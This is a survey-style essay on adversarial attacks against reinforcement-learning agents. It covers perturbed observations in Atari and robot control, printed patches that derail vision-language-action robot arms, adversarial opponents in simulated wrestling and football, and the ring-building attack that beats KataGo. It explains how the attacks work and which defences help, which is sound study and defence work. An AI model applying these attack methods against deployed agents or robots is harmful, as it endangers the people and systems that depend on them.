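A classifier's mistake ends with the image, but an agent's mistake changes what happens next. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this kind of attack a formal definition, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. The environment itself stays unchanged. In each true state s, the attacker shows the agent a false state ν(s) from a permitted set B(s), usually all observations within ε of the real one. The agent acts on ν(s), but the next state s′ depends on s. The agent's expected future reward is then

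V(s) = average of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′) ], with a drawn from π(· | ν(s)) and s′ from T(s, a)

where R is the reward and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An opponent who plays by the rules does the reverse. It changes the true state, and the victim observes that state correctly.

Small errors can add up over time in this setting. Suppose the false observations change the agent's action with probability at most δ at each step. After t steps, the chance that the game has left its normal course is at most about tδ. Rewards at step t count γᵗ as much as immediate ones, so the expected loss grows with δ times the sum of tγᵗ over all steps, which equals δγ/(1 − γ)². Zhang and colleagues proved a bound of this form:

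loss ≤ 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max · δ

R_max is the largest possible reward for one step. If γ is 0.99, the bound is about 19,800 · R_max · δ. An agent can't lose more than 200 · R_max in total, so the bound is uninformative once δ exceeds about 1%.

Many wrong actions do little harm. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) call a state critical if a random action there would sharply lower the agent's overall reward. Early attackers exploited differences in how much a wrong action matters. As Zhang and colleagues recount, Kos and Song used the agent's value estimates to guide the search for noise, and Lin and colleagues attacked only at selected moments and lured the agent towards a state of their choice.

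Timing can matter more than the size of each error. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, tested agents that control simulated robots. One agent, a two-legged walker that takes only 17 numbers as input, earned a reward of 4,662 without interference and 4,628 when random noise moved each rescaled input by up to 0.05. An attack with the same limit that changed the agent's action as much as possible at every step only reduced the reward to 4,507. But an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to choose the errors reduced it to 336. On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, however, the step-by-step attack alone cut the reward from 5,048 to 918.

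The linear account predicts that agents with fewer inputs are harder to fool. The walker has only 17 inputs, and its attacker did need a larger budget than the Atari attackers, although rescaled joint readings and pixel values are hard to compare. The attack still worked, probably because small effects can also add up across time.

### Over-sensitive or deceived?

One way to test a suspected cause is to try a remedy aimed at it. Zhang and colleagues first tried ordinary adversarial training, which partly protects classifiers, and it mostly failed. A walker attacked during half of its training steps ended up with a reward of about −11 even without attacks. A Pong agent trained in a similar way still lost by the maximum 21 points under attack. One likely reason is that an agent's training signal depends on how well it performs. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026)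 explains that attacks that are too strong can make the task unsolvable, which leaves the agent nothing to learn from. A classifier doesn't have this problem, because every training image keeps its label however badly the classifier does.

Zhang and colleagues then added a penalty to the training objective. For each state the agent visits, the penalty measures how far its choice of action could shift if an attacker changed the observation within the budget. An ordinary Pong agent won by 21 points normally but lost by 21 when a ten-step attack changed each pixel's value by at most 1/255. The agent trained with the penalty won by 21 with or without the attack. In Freeway, another Atari game, the penalty raised the score under attack from 0 to 23.7, compared with 33.9 without an attack. This is the most direct evidence that over-sensitivity causes the failures, because the penalty targets only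 over-sensitivity.

The protection is weaker for the simulated walker. Li and colleagues found that newer attacks reduced the score of Zhang and colleagues' version from 4,875 to 997. The score of Li and colleagues' own method fell from 4,732 to 2,699.

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) shows that an agent can, in principle, be robust without performing worse when there is no attacker. If the attacker may only make changes that leave the best action the same, the policy that is best without an attacker is also best against one. The paper attributes the sensitivity of ordinarily trained agents to their training objective, which corresponds to a small average error, whereas robustness requires a small worst-case error. Li and colleagues add that ordinary training tends to settle on policies that score well but are fragile, while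 training against the strongest attacker tends to get stuck on policies that are robust but score badly. Both explanations resemble one for images, that nothing in ordinary training favors robust features over fragile ones.

Some attacks on observations succeed for a different reason. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image generator to produce false but realistic observations that fit what the agent has seen so far. In one example, the attacker removes a pedestrian from the camera image as a car approaches a crossing. The attack defeated defences that had withstood noise, and cut rewards by more than 50% in various environments.

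But an agent that drives on when it sees an empty crossing is responding sensibly to a false observation. The equivalent for a classifier would be replacing the panda photograph with one of a gibbon. Making the agent less sensitive would not help, and could be dangerous if it made the agent ignore real pedestrians. Even Huang and colleagues' experiments contain a borderline case. When they let the attacker change a few pixels by a lot, the best perturbation in one Pong frame drew a second ball below the real one, which a person might also have followed.

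### Directions shared between games

If fragile patterns explain the attacks, a perturbation that works at one moment should work at others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2021) tested this on six Atari games. Korkmaz computed a perturbation for one randomly chosen frame and added it to every frame of another round. The perturbations were small enough that random noise of the same size lowered the agent's score by less than 8% of the range between its normal score and the worst possible one.

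The fixed pattern reduced performance by 52% to 100% of that range when made with a method that concentrates the change in fewer pixels. In a James Bond game, it did much more damage than computing a new perturbation for every frame (61% compared with 10%). The fixed pattern repeatedly pushed the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles, whereas the new perturbations caused a different error each time.

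Korkmaz then added patterns computed in one game to the screen of another. The losses ranged from 31% to 99%, which suggests that agents in different games rely on related fragile features. But this result depends heavily on the method. Another standard attack, which spreads the change more widely, caused losses below 4% in three of the six games. Patterns from ordinary agents also harmed adversarially trained ones. One computed on an ordinary agent for the game CrazyClimber caused a 66% loss for an adversarially trained Pong agent.

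Korkmaz interprets the shared directions as evidence that the games themselves contain non-robust features, in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. The linear account also predicts some of this sharing, because if each action's score is a weighted sum of the inputs, adding one action's weights to the input raises that action's score in every state. Korkmaz proves that such a direction can do lasting damage. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes the shared directions as a sign of approximately linear structure. Neither account fully explains transfer between games. A pattern that predicts a good move in CrazyClimber has no obvious meaning in Pong, and two linear policies need not have similar weights. All the agents were variants of deep Q-networks, so the similarity may come partly from how such networks process any screen.

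Ordinary agents can also fail without an attacker. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) rotated the screen of the game BankHeist by 1.4 degrees, or shifted it by one pixel in each direction, and the agent lost more than 98% of its score. This is plausibly because training covers too little variation. The game always draws its walls in the same place, so the agent has no chance to learn that a shifted picture means the same thing.

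Adversarial training did not remove this fragility and sometimes made it worse. An adversarially trained agent's performance collapsed over a wide range of brightness changes, while an ordinary agent's barely fell. The evidence doesn't all support Korkmaz's conclusion that ordinary agents are more robust overall. Under blur, one adversarially trained BankHeist agent lost 0.3% of its score, while the ordinary agent lost 98%. Adversarial training had similarly mixed effects on Ford and colleagues' classifiers. These similar side effects in agents and classifiers are better evidence of a shared cause than the fact that adversarial training works in both.

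### Robots that follow instructions

The attack also works on vision-language-action models, which are recent large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that performance nearly collapsed on several sets of simulated tasks when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255, the usual limit for attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

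Physical objects can have a similar effect. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a printed square 18 centimetres wide, placed in view of the camera, cut a real robot arm's success from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues used a ball with a specially computed surface texture, which lowered the average success of two models by 31.2% and 39.9%. Such objects are easy to see, but they don't change what the robot should do, so the failures still count as over-sensitivity. The printed square did less damage in tasks with short, tightly constrained movements, because the robot could correct small deviations before it finished.

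These attacks also transfer between models. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), patches built on one model reduced another model's average success rate to 61.5% when they covered 5% of the image, and to 20.75% when they covered 10%.

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) required the attacker to leave the model's internal representation of the robot's own body largely intact. Tightening this constraint weakened the attack until it did no more harm than a patch of random noise. This suggests that the attacks work largely by corrupting the model's information about where the robot is. But strictly limiting changes to any important part of the network might weaken an attack, so a comparison with limits on other features would strengthen the evidence.

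### Two wasted stones

Go is a harder test because its board can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* therefore limits the attacker to two added moves instead of using the usual limit on perturbation size. The attacker takes a position from a recorded game and adds either one black and one white stone, or one stone and a pass, so that it is still the same player's turn.

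The added moves must not matter, so Lan and colleagues checked them using a strong version of KataGo with 800 visits as an examiner. The examiner's estimate of the chance of winning could change by at most 0.1, and each added stone had to be worth about as little as a pass. The stones also had to lie in territory that one side already controlled. Because the same stones might also cause the examiner to misjudge the position, Lan and colleagues made its search include the best move from the original position.

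They counted two kinds of failure. In one, the victim's estimate of its winning chances was roughly right before the change but wrong by at least 0.5 afterwards. In the other, the victim chose a sound move before the change but afterwards chose one that lowered its winning chances by at least 0.5. The table shows the share of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games in which the attack on KataGo succeeded.

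| KataGo's visits | Wrong estimate, up to two stones | Losing move, up to two stones | Losing move, one stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% | 79% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% | 21% |

An attack counts as a success if it finds a single failure anywhere in a game, and an average game offers about 600,000 altered positions. These rates therefore show that failures exist near most games, not that most altered positions cause one. The mistakes are still real. Three amateur players checked 100 examples and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and accepted the rest after discussion. They recognised every losing move by networks without search as a mistake, but only 70% of those by engines with search.

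Search can find a good move even when the policy gives it a low probability, but 50 visits may not be enough if the added stones make that probability very low. Lan and colleagues did not establish how many visits would remove the problem.

The results only partly support the idea that these are ordinary errors that become rarer as engines improve. Without search, KataGo was the strongest of the four engines tested and the hardest to trick into a losing move. But its estimates of who was winning were easier to corrupt than those of Leela Zero, a much weaker engine.

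Wang and colleagues object that the altered move history is unrealistic, which is true even of the one-stone version, since the attacker has to add a pass. This objection would undermine the comparison with images if the strange history, rather than the stones, caused the blunders.

Some evidence suggests that the move history matters. Lan and colleagues noticed that the networks relied too much on the most recent move. They averaged KataGo's policy over the real history and a reordered one that ended with a different move. This reduced the success of one-stone attacks on the network without search from 84% to 58%, and of two-stone attacks from 100% to 89%. The order of moves explains part of the weakness, but it is unclear how much, because the average still gave half its weight to the misleading history. A better test would present the same altered board with a plausible history, or with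 none.

Even if the history explained everything, the result would still be evidence about the cause. In games between strong players, the last move usually needs a response, so a network that favors replies near it will usually do well. When the last move is pointless, the same preference leads to a mistake. Like the fragile textures in photographs, this pattern predicts well but breaks easily, except that one large change is enough to break it.

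### How much of the cause carries over

There is a strong case that tiny changes fool agents that read screens, cameras or joint positions for the same reason they fool image classifiers. The same attacks work, they transfer between separately trained networks, and penalizing over-sensitivity prevents many of the failures. The main difference is that agents act over time, so an attacker can turn small errors into a large loss.

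The evidence from Go is weaker and suggests a less specific cause. Many faint effects adding up cannot explain a blunder after only two added stones, but reliance on a usually helpful cue can. That reliance could also matter in a normal game, where an opponent can create unusual positions with its own moves, though it cannot edit KataGo's observations or waste its turns. Lan and colleagues' attack shows that irrelevant stones can make a superhuman engine's network misjudge a position, whereas in the cyclic attack KataGo misjudges the stones that decide the game.

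## How can an opponent win only by what it makes its rival observe?

An opponent that plays by the rules still controls part of what its rival observes, because the opponent's position is part of the input to the rival's network at every step. Gleave and colleagues tested whether this influence is enough to beat a well-trained agent.

The experiments used four two-player games in a physics simulator. You Shall Not Pass is a contest between a runner and a blocker. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out between two humanoids, and Sumo Humans is a wrestling match between two humanoids in a round arena. Sumo Ants is the same match between four-legged robots. In every game, each agent observes the position, speed and contact forces of its own joints, but only the position of its opponent's joints.

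Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, which takes about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker is rewarded for a win and penalised for a loss or a draw, only at the end of each game, so the reward does not specifically encourage odd behaviour. Yet the attacking goalkeeper in Kick and Defend, like the blocker, never stands up.

In Sumo Humans, a wrestler that falls over loses at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the arena instead. Its success varied a lot between victims, even though they were trained the same way from different random starting weights. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two others, the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did.

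A runner can fall without being touched because a two-legged body needs constant correction. Jiang and colleagues measured how fragile this balance is by forcing victims to take some random actions. In You Shall Not Pass, the runner failed in 52% of games without random actions, in 57% when they came at random moments, and in 79% when the same number came at moments their method had identified as critical. An attacker can therefore bring the runner down by disturbing its actions only briefly, at the right moments.

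Later studies found the original attack weaker than the blocker's 86% win rate suggests. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) repeated it and compared it with a new attack, which trains a second network to imitate the victim and gives the attacker its prediction of the victim's next action. Jiang and colleagues also repeated the original attack and compared it with one in which a language model writes the attacker's reward. The table shows how often each attacker won.

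| Game | Original attack, Bui and colleagues | Their own attack | Original attack, Jiang and colleagues | Their own attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 56% | 67% | 51% | 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 48% | 89% | 68% | 91% |
| Sumo Humans | 22% | 72% | 37% | 65% |

One likely reason for the gap is that Gleave and colleagues reported the best of five attackers. In Bui and colleagues' version, a normal blocker won 38% of games, and the original attack won 18 percentage points more. In Jiang and colleagues' version, the original attack won 51%, hardly more than the 47% that a normal blocker won in the original study.

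The newer attacks win more often, but they are weaker evidence that an opponent can win only by what it makes its rival observe. In Sumo Humans, Jiang and colleagues reward the attacker for staying upright, controlling the ring and gaining a physical advantage, so it may win simply by wrestling better.

### Hiding the opponent

Gleave and colleagues separated the effects of observation and physical interference by hiding the attacking blocker from the runner. They kept the runner's weights the same but replaced its reading of the blocker's position with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. This "masked" runner won 99% of its games against the same blocker, which had beaten the unmasked runner 86% of the time. The blocker's body was evidently no real obstacle, and the unmasked runner lost because of what it observed.

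But masking is a poor defence. Against a normal blocker, which does get in the way, the masked runner lost 78% of games and the sighted one lost 47%. The opponent's position is useful information, but the runner uses it badly in some situations. An ideal reasoner would never do worse with more information, because it could always ignore the extra.

Bui and colleagues ran the reverse test, hiding the victim from the attacker. A normal blocker won 38% of its games when it could see the runner and 1% when it could not. The original attacker's win rate fell much less, from 56% to 48%. This attacker hardly depends on seeing the runner, so its movements work almost like a fixed pattern. Similarly, Korkmaz found that a perturbation computed for one Atari frame disrupted the agent throughout another round.

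The masked runner's success also shows that the prone blocker's exact posture should have had little effect on how the runner moved, so the sighted runner's fall is a case of over-sensitivity.

Masking doesn't explain why the runner is over-sensitive. The fixed value that replaced the attacker's position was familiar to the runner, so masking removed both the particular posture the attacker had found and the unfamiliarity of any opponent on the floor. The runner might fall only because it has never met such an opponent.

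### Is a strange opponent enough?

Strange behavior alone isn't enough for an opponent to win. Gleave and colleagues tried one opponent that took random actions and another that applied no force to its joints, and both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in the sumo games. A humanoid that applies no force collapses, so the runner can evidently cope with a blocker on the floor. The attacker wins because of how it lies and moves there.

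Kick and Defend is an exception, because the random and motionless opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games there, depending on the victim. The trained goalkeeper in Bui and colleagues' version won only 28%, which suggests that an unfamiliar goalkeeper can disrupt the kicker without any optimisation. The comparison is rough, because the two studies may not have used the same kicker, and a goalkeeper also wins when the kicker misses for unrelated reasons.

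Measurements inside the victim's network support the same conclusion as the results from You Shall Not Pass. Gleave and colleagues recorded 128 internal values of the policy network at each step. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, to the values from 20,000 steps of play against one normal opponent. They then used the model to calculate the likelihood of the values recorded against other opponents.

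The attacker's games produced the least likely values, but the random opponent's games produced values only slightly more likely. Yet the attacker beats the runner most of the time, while the random opponent almost never does. In Sumo Humans, even other normal opponents produced values as unlikely as random play did. Unusual internal activity is therefore common in games that the victim has no special trouble with.

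In a two-dimensional map of the victim network's internal values in Kick and Defend, the values from the attacker's games were the most spread out, followed by those from random play and then normal play. But none of these statistics shows that the unusual activity causes the loss. The network's input also includes the state of the victim's own joints, so a robot that has already started to fall will produce unusual values whatever made it fall.

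Another way to test unfamiliarity is to restrict how strange the attacker may be. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, gave the attacker only partial control of the opponent. At each step, the opponent follows the attacker's policy α′ with probability ε and its normal policy α otherwise:

π(a | s) = (1 − ε) · α(a | s) + ε · α′(a | s)

Here ε measures the attacker's control over the opponent, not the size of a change to an image. In a sumo game between many-legged robots, Liu and colleagues compared an attacker limited to ε = 0.2 with an unrestricted one that won equally often. The restricted attacker shifted the distribution of the victim's observations much less. An attacker therefore does not need to depart far from normal play to win as often.

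How much this reveals about the cause depends on how the restricted attacker won. Its body followed a competent wrestler's policy for most of the game, so some of its wins may have been ordinary. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, two equal wrestlers would each average 0.5. Attackers with ε = 0.3 averaged 0.59, and attackers with full control averaged 0.90. Most of the attack's power seems to depend on being free to behave unusually.

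Together, these results rule out the simplest version of the coverage explanation, that a victim fails whenever its observations are unlike those it saw in training. Some unfamiliar observations are harmless and others make it fail, and finding the harmful ones takes a search. The same is true of noise in images, but it would be true of any system with rare faults, so this similarity doesn't show that the two kinds of attack have the same cause.

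### Does a larger observation make the attack easier?

The linear and geometric accounts of image attacks predict that vulnerability increases with the number of inputs, so Gleave and colleagues looked for the same effect in robots. The attacker's joint positions make up 15 of the victim's inputs in Sumo Ants and 24 in Sumo Humans. As predicted, the attack was much less successful in Sumo Ants.

But the two games differ in more than the number of inputs. A four-legged robot is harder to topple than a two-legged one, so the same wrong action may do it less harm. The difference in the number of inputs is also small. If every input contributed equally to a weighted sum, going from 15 to 24 inputs would make the largest possible shift only 1.6 times as large.

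The scoring of draws also complicates the comparison. In Bui and colleagues' version of Sumo Ants, the victim could often get a draw by jumping to the ground without touching its opponent, whereas Gleave and colleagues counted an untouched fall as a loss. Under these more lenient rules, Bui and colleagues' attacker won only 3% of games but kept the victim from winning in 80%, while a normal opponent did so in 56%.

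In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) made a cleaner comparison by changing the number of inputs within one game. In Simple Push, two agents move around a plane with two landmarks, a target and a decoy, and only the defender knows which is which. The aggressor scores by being closer to the target than the defender is. The original attack failed in this game, whichever side the attacker played.

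Czempin and Gleave then let each agent send one of 50 symbols to the other at every step. The symbols affect neither the movement nor the score, and since the agents are rivals, the best policy is to ignore them. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (2022) studies attacks made only through such messages. The attacker's message depends only on the current state. The attacker cannot hide the true state, change the environment or the rewards, or see the victim's actions, so it would have no influence without the channel.

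With 50 symbols, the attack on Simple Push succeeded when the attacker played the defender. It earned almost twice as much as the normal defender had after equally long training. An attacker playing the aggressor gained little, even after training for twice as many steps as its victim. Czempin and Gleave suggest that this is because the aggressor has to watch the defender to learn where the target is, while the defender already has this information. If so, a victim is easier to mislead when it needs information from its opponent's behavior.

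The attack worked with 50 or more symbols and failed with fewer than 25, so input size appears to matter. The victim receives each symbol as a row of 50 numbers, of which one is 1 and the rest are 0, so the attacker can't push all 50 slightly in a harmful direction, as it could with pixels. The account in which many tiny effects add up therefore does not explain why more symbols help.

Two other explanations fit better. A larger set of symbols gives the attacker more to try, and one may happen to disrupt the victim. Each symbol may also appear less often in training. If agents used all symbols equally often, each would appear in 10% of messages with ten symbols but only 2% with 50. Training against two opponents instead of one made the aggressor much harder to exploit, which fits the idea that its training had covered too little. The evidence on input size may therefore partly reflect training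 coverage.

### A bystander across the road

A victim with very few inputs can also fail, and the cause can be an input it never needed. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) simulates a robot that carries two boxes to a cart while a person walks on the other side of a road that neither can cross. The robot reads only 12 numbers. Two of them are the person's coordinates, which don't affect its task.

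Lim and Soh trained five robots alongside a person who moved at random, and all five came close to the maximum score of 6. When the person instead followed a policy trained to lower a robot's score, average scores fell by up to 126%, to below zero. Typically, the person loitered near the edge of the map and the robot stopped moving. In one game, the robot stopped on the way to the second box and stayed there until time ran out.

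The robots are clearly over-sensitive here, since the right actions are the same wherever the person stands. The simplest way for a network to ignore an input is to give it a weight of zero, but Lim and Soh found that the weights on the person's coordinates never shrank to zero in training. Attackers trained against one robot sometimes worked on another, and one lowered the score of a robot it hadn't trained against by 6.05 points. This suggests the robots had learned similar weaknesses.

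*Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) gives a plausible reason. In its experiments, adding irrelevant inputs to ordinary reinforcement-learning tasks lowers performance even without an attacker. A large enough network could learn to ignore these inputs, but with limited training it can give them too much weight when they correlate with the state of the task or the time elapsed in the episode. For example, a person on a random walk tends to get farther from the starting point over time, so the robot could easily learn to rely on the person's position, even though it is irrelevant.

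Lim and Soh also found a remedy. Their random walker changed direction at every step, so it stayed mostly in one area. They trained new robots with a person who walked 5 to 15 steps in one direction before turning, and so covered much more of the map. These robots scored between 5.27 and 5.60 in every pairing with the attackers. The result would be stronger if all the attackers had trained against the new robots, but Lim and Soh don't make clear whether they did.

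The new robots didn't set the weights on the person's coordinates to zero either. Lim and Soh suspect that the robots learned to respond correctly to the person's position wherever it was, rather than to ignore it. In this case thin training coverage explains the over-sensitivity, because training had never corrected the original robot's responses to a person near the edge of the map.

Two coordinates are also too few for tiny effects to add up across many inputs. High dimension may make attacks easier to find, but this robot shows that they can succeed without it.

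### What retraining changes

If thin training coverage is the cause, a victim should improve after training against its attacker. Gleave and colleagues continued training the runner against the prone blocker, and the blocker's win rate dropped to about 10%. But the runner lost its ability to deal with normal blockers. A runner trained against both kinds kept most of its skill, though the normal blocker's win rate against it rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner relied on features that are useful against normal opponents but easy to manipulate, like the non-robust features in photographs.

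Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the retrained runners. These attackers won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner, but they won in a different way, by lying where the runner would trip over them. The researchers take this as a sign that retraining protected the runner against confusion but left it open to physical interference. That reading is reasonable, though it would take a masking test on the new attackers to show how much of their success came from contact alone.

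Retraining can work better if the attacker keeps adapting. Liu and colleagues trained the sumo victim and its attacker together, with the attacker learning much faster, so the victim always faced something close to its worst opponent. Attackers with full control then averaged only 0.50 against it, down from 0.90, no better than an equal opponent. This is the best evidence among these studies that training can remove a robot's weakness to opponents, at least against attackers of that strength.

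Results in larger games have been less encouraging. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders that belong to neither side to disrupt agents in the strategy game StarCraft II and in simulated traffic. The victims' win rate fell from 95% to 8% on one StarCraft map and from 100% to 12% on a simulated motorway. On another StarCraft map, retraining the victims against the bystanders raised their win rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%.

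Because these bystanders share roads and battlefields with their victims, they can obstruct the victims as well as mislead them. The attack is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of observation than the examples of the masked runner and the robot with the boxes.

Peng and colleagues did, however, test a remedy for one specific cause by giving the victims a defence designed for noise in observations. It raised the victims' win rate under attack only from 4% to 6% in a simple StarCraft battle, and from 28% to 44% at a simulated road junction. If both kinds of attack worked because of over-sensitivity to small changes, this defence should have helped more.

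The defence may have failed because the bystanders won by obstruction, which no treatment of observations can prevent. Or it may have kept the victims steady only under small changes to familiar observations, while the bystanders caused much larger ones. Gleave and colleagues' prone blocker would allow a better test, because its body is hardly an obstacle. Researchers could set it against a runner trained with the penalty that protected the Pong agent from noise. If that runner stayed on its feet, the two attacks would share a cause in a much stronger sense than these experiments have established.

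## Why do superhuman Go engines lose large circular groups?

KataGo plays far better than any human and searches through possible continuations before every move, yet it loses large groups of stones to an opponent with the skill of a beginner. Ordinary weakness could explain why the simulated robots fall, since they are not especially good at their games, but it doesn't explain KataGo's losses. Researchers have also looked inside KataGo's network for the source of the mistake, so the cyclic attack is an unusually good case for comparing the cause of a game exploit with the causes proposed for attacks on image classifiers.

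### A game against the attacker

Wang and colleagues describe one typical game in detail. The attacker plays White, and KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move.

The attacker plays poorly from the start. Before move 10, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is above 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have a large advantage. On move 20, the attacker begins a small square group in one quarter of the board, which by normal standards is dead. The attacker plays most of its other stones on the second and third lines from the edge and leaves the centre to KataGo. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helps the attacker later, because KataGo can safely ignore several moves in an area where it is already strong.

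On move 74, the attacker starts to use its dead stones. Over more than a hundred moves, it encircles KataGo's stones in the top left, which join up into an isolated ring around the dead stones. As late as move 189, KataGo could save this ring with one simple move and win by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues think that even someone who has played for a few months might find that move. KataGo plays elsewhere, and the ring can no longer escape. The game lasts another 109 moves, but KataGo cannot make up the loss.

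KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of such a game, then collapses, often only one move before the attacker captures the ring. The attacker's own network gives less confident estimates that change more slowly.

So KataGo's value estimate is wrong, as well as its choice of moves. The search has trouble correcting the mistake because it scores positions with the same estimate. If the search stops before the capture, nearly every continuation looks like a win, and the move that would save the group looks no better than the others.

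### How the attacker learns to build rings

The attacker trains against a frozen copy of KataGo and uses KataGo's network inside its search. On the attacker's turns, the search chooses moves by the same rule as KataGo's search. On KataGo's turns, it draws a move at random, using the probabilities from KataGo's policy. The averages and visit counts used in the attacker's rule exclude positions where KataGo is to move, unless the game has ended.

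An ordinary search evaluates each move against the opponent's best reply, so it gives a low score to a trap with an easy way out. The attacker's search uses the replies KataGo would probably play, so it gives the same trap a high score if KataGo's policy assigns the way out a very low probability.

This prediction is simplified because it leaves out KataGo's search. Simulating that search in full would multiply the attacker's computation by KataGo's number of visits. The simplification causes the attacker to lose some games. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that the attacker lost. In four of them, the attacker could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but let KataGo save it. In some of these cases, the attacker had wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend.

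The attacker's network starts with random weights, partly because the attacker has no access to KataGo's weights and partly to encourage it to explore unusual strategies. It is also much smaller than KataGo's, with 6 blocks of layers instead of 40. A random player loses almost every game against a strong one, which gives it little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the network to also predict things such as who would own each point at the end, so it could learn even from lost games. They first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever the attacker won often enough. After 11 versions without search, they gave the strongest version search and raised its visits in steps from 2 to 131,072.

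Before it found the weakness with rings, this method produced an attacker that got KataGo to pass too soon. Training that attacker took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues blocked the attack with a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing while a move could still change the result. They then trained a new attacker against the version of KataGo that had this rule.

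The new attacker also came to rely on rings only later in training. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating KataGo playing without search by luring it into building one large group with few liberties, amid many single stones that KataGo could capture. KataGo would often fill one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups, and then lose both. Most of these large groups were not rings. Rings became the main method at around 270 million steps, and the attacker began to consistently beat KataGo playing with more search only near 500 million. This suggests that KataGo's network misjudges other large groups too, and that its search is worst at correcting mistakes about rings.

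Whether an engine loses these groups also depends on its playing style. As the attacker improved against later versions of KataGo, it won less often against the earliest one. Wang and colleagues suspect that this weak version was no better at detecting the danger but, like a human beginner, made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save the group.

Training the final attacker took about 2,223 days on a V100 graphics processor, about 14% of the at least 15,881 days needed to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of games against KataGo with the passing rule and 4,096 visits. The final attacker won 95.7% under these conditions and 97.3% without the rule, so the rule does not explain its success. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is much stronger than the best human players.

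The attacker plays at a novice's level. It ranked at around 17 kyu on the online server KGS, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public. Shin Jin-seo's 2–1 win over KataGo in July 2026 differs from an exploit because Shin, the world's top-ranked player, had a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Unusual play alone is not enough to beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues tried simple strategies such as playing random moves near the edge, filling the board in a spiral and mirroring KataGo's moves. None worked well against KataGo with the passing rule. The simulated runner also coped with a blocker that simply collapsed.

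### A count that never reaches the end

David Wu, KataGo's developer, has proposed an explanation based on how a convolutional network moves information around the board. Each convolution computes new numbers for every point from the numbers at that point and its eight neighbours. Information about a stone therefore travels one point per convolution and takes many layers to cross the board.

To judge whether a group is safe, the network needs something like the group's total number of liberties. Wu's conjecture is that it learns to pass partial counts from stone to stone. Suppose that the stones of a group lie in a row, numbered from west to east, and that stone i touches ℓ(i) liberties. After t steps, the count that reaches stone i from the east is

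Eₜ(i) = ℓ(i + 1) + Eₜ₋₁(i + 1), with E₀(i) = 0

This is the number of liberties that the next t stones touch. A similar count arrives from the west, and the network can add both counts to the stone's own liberties. If the group is a line or branches like a tree, each count stops growing at the end of the group, and the total is correct as long as no two stones share a liberty.

A liberty count that passes from stone to stone around a ring has no endpoint, so it can include the same liberties more than once. Suppose 20 stones form the outline of a 6 × 6 square and have five liberties in total. After 20 steps in one direction, the count has gone around once and reached 5. After 40 steps, it has gone around twice and reached 10. If the count moves one step per block, KataGo's 40 blocks are enough for two circuits.

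Now suppose the attacker's surrounding stones have seven liberties, and each side has to capture the other to survive. The ring loses this race because it has only five liberties, but a count of 10 makes it look safe. These numbers illustrate a conjecture and are not measurements from KataGo. Wu said he was more than 70% confident the conjecture was broadly right.

He gave a less technical explanation in *Ars Technica article about go*, a discussion on a Go forum. He said that the network in effect moves along the group in every direction, counting eyes as well as liberties, until it reaches each end. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble. On a large ring, the network never reaches an end and counts the same eyes and liberties two, three or four times.

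Training rarely corrects this mistake, partly because large rings seldom occur. Wu adds that many of those that do are safe anyway. Players call an eye false if the opponent can normally destroy it by capturing some of the stones around it. In a ring, those stones may also connect around the other side, so a false eye can keep the group alive. A network that overrates rings will therefore often be right about them by luck.

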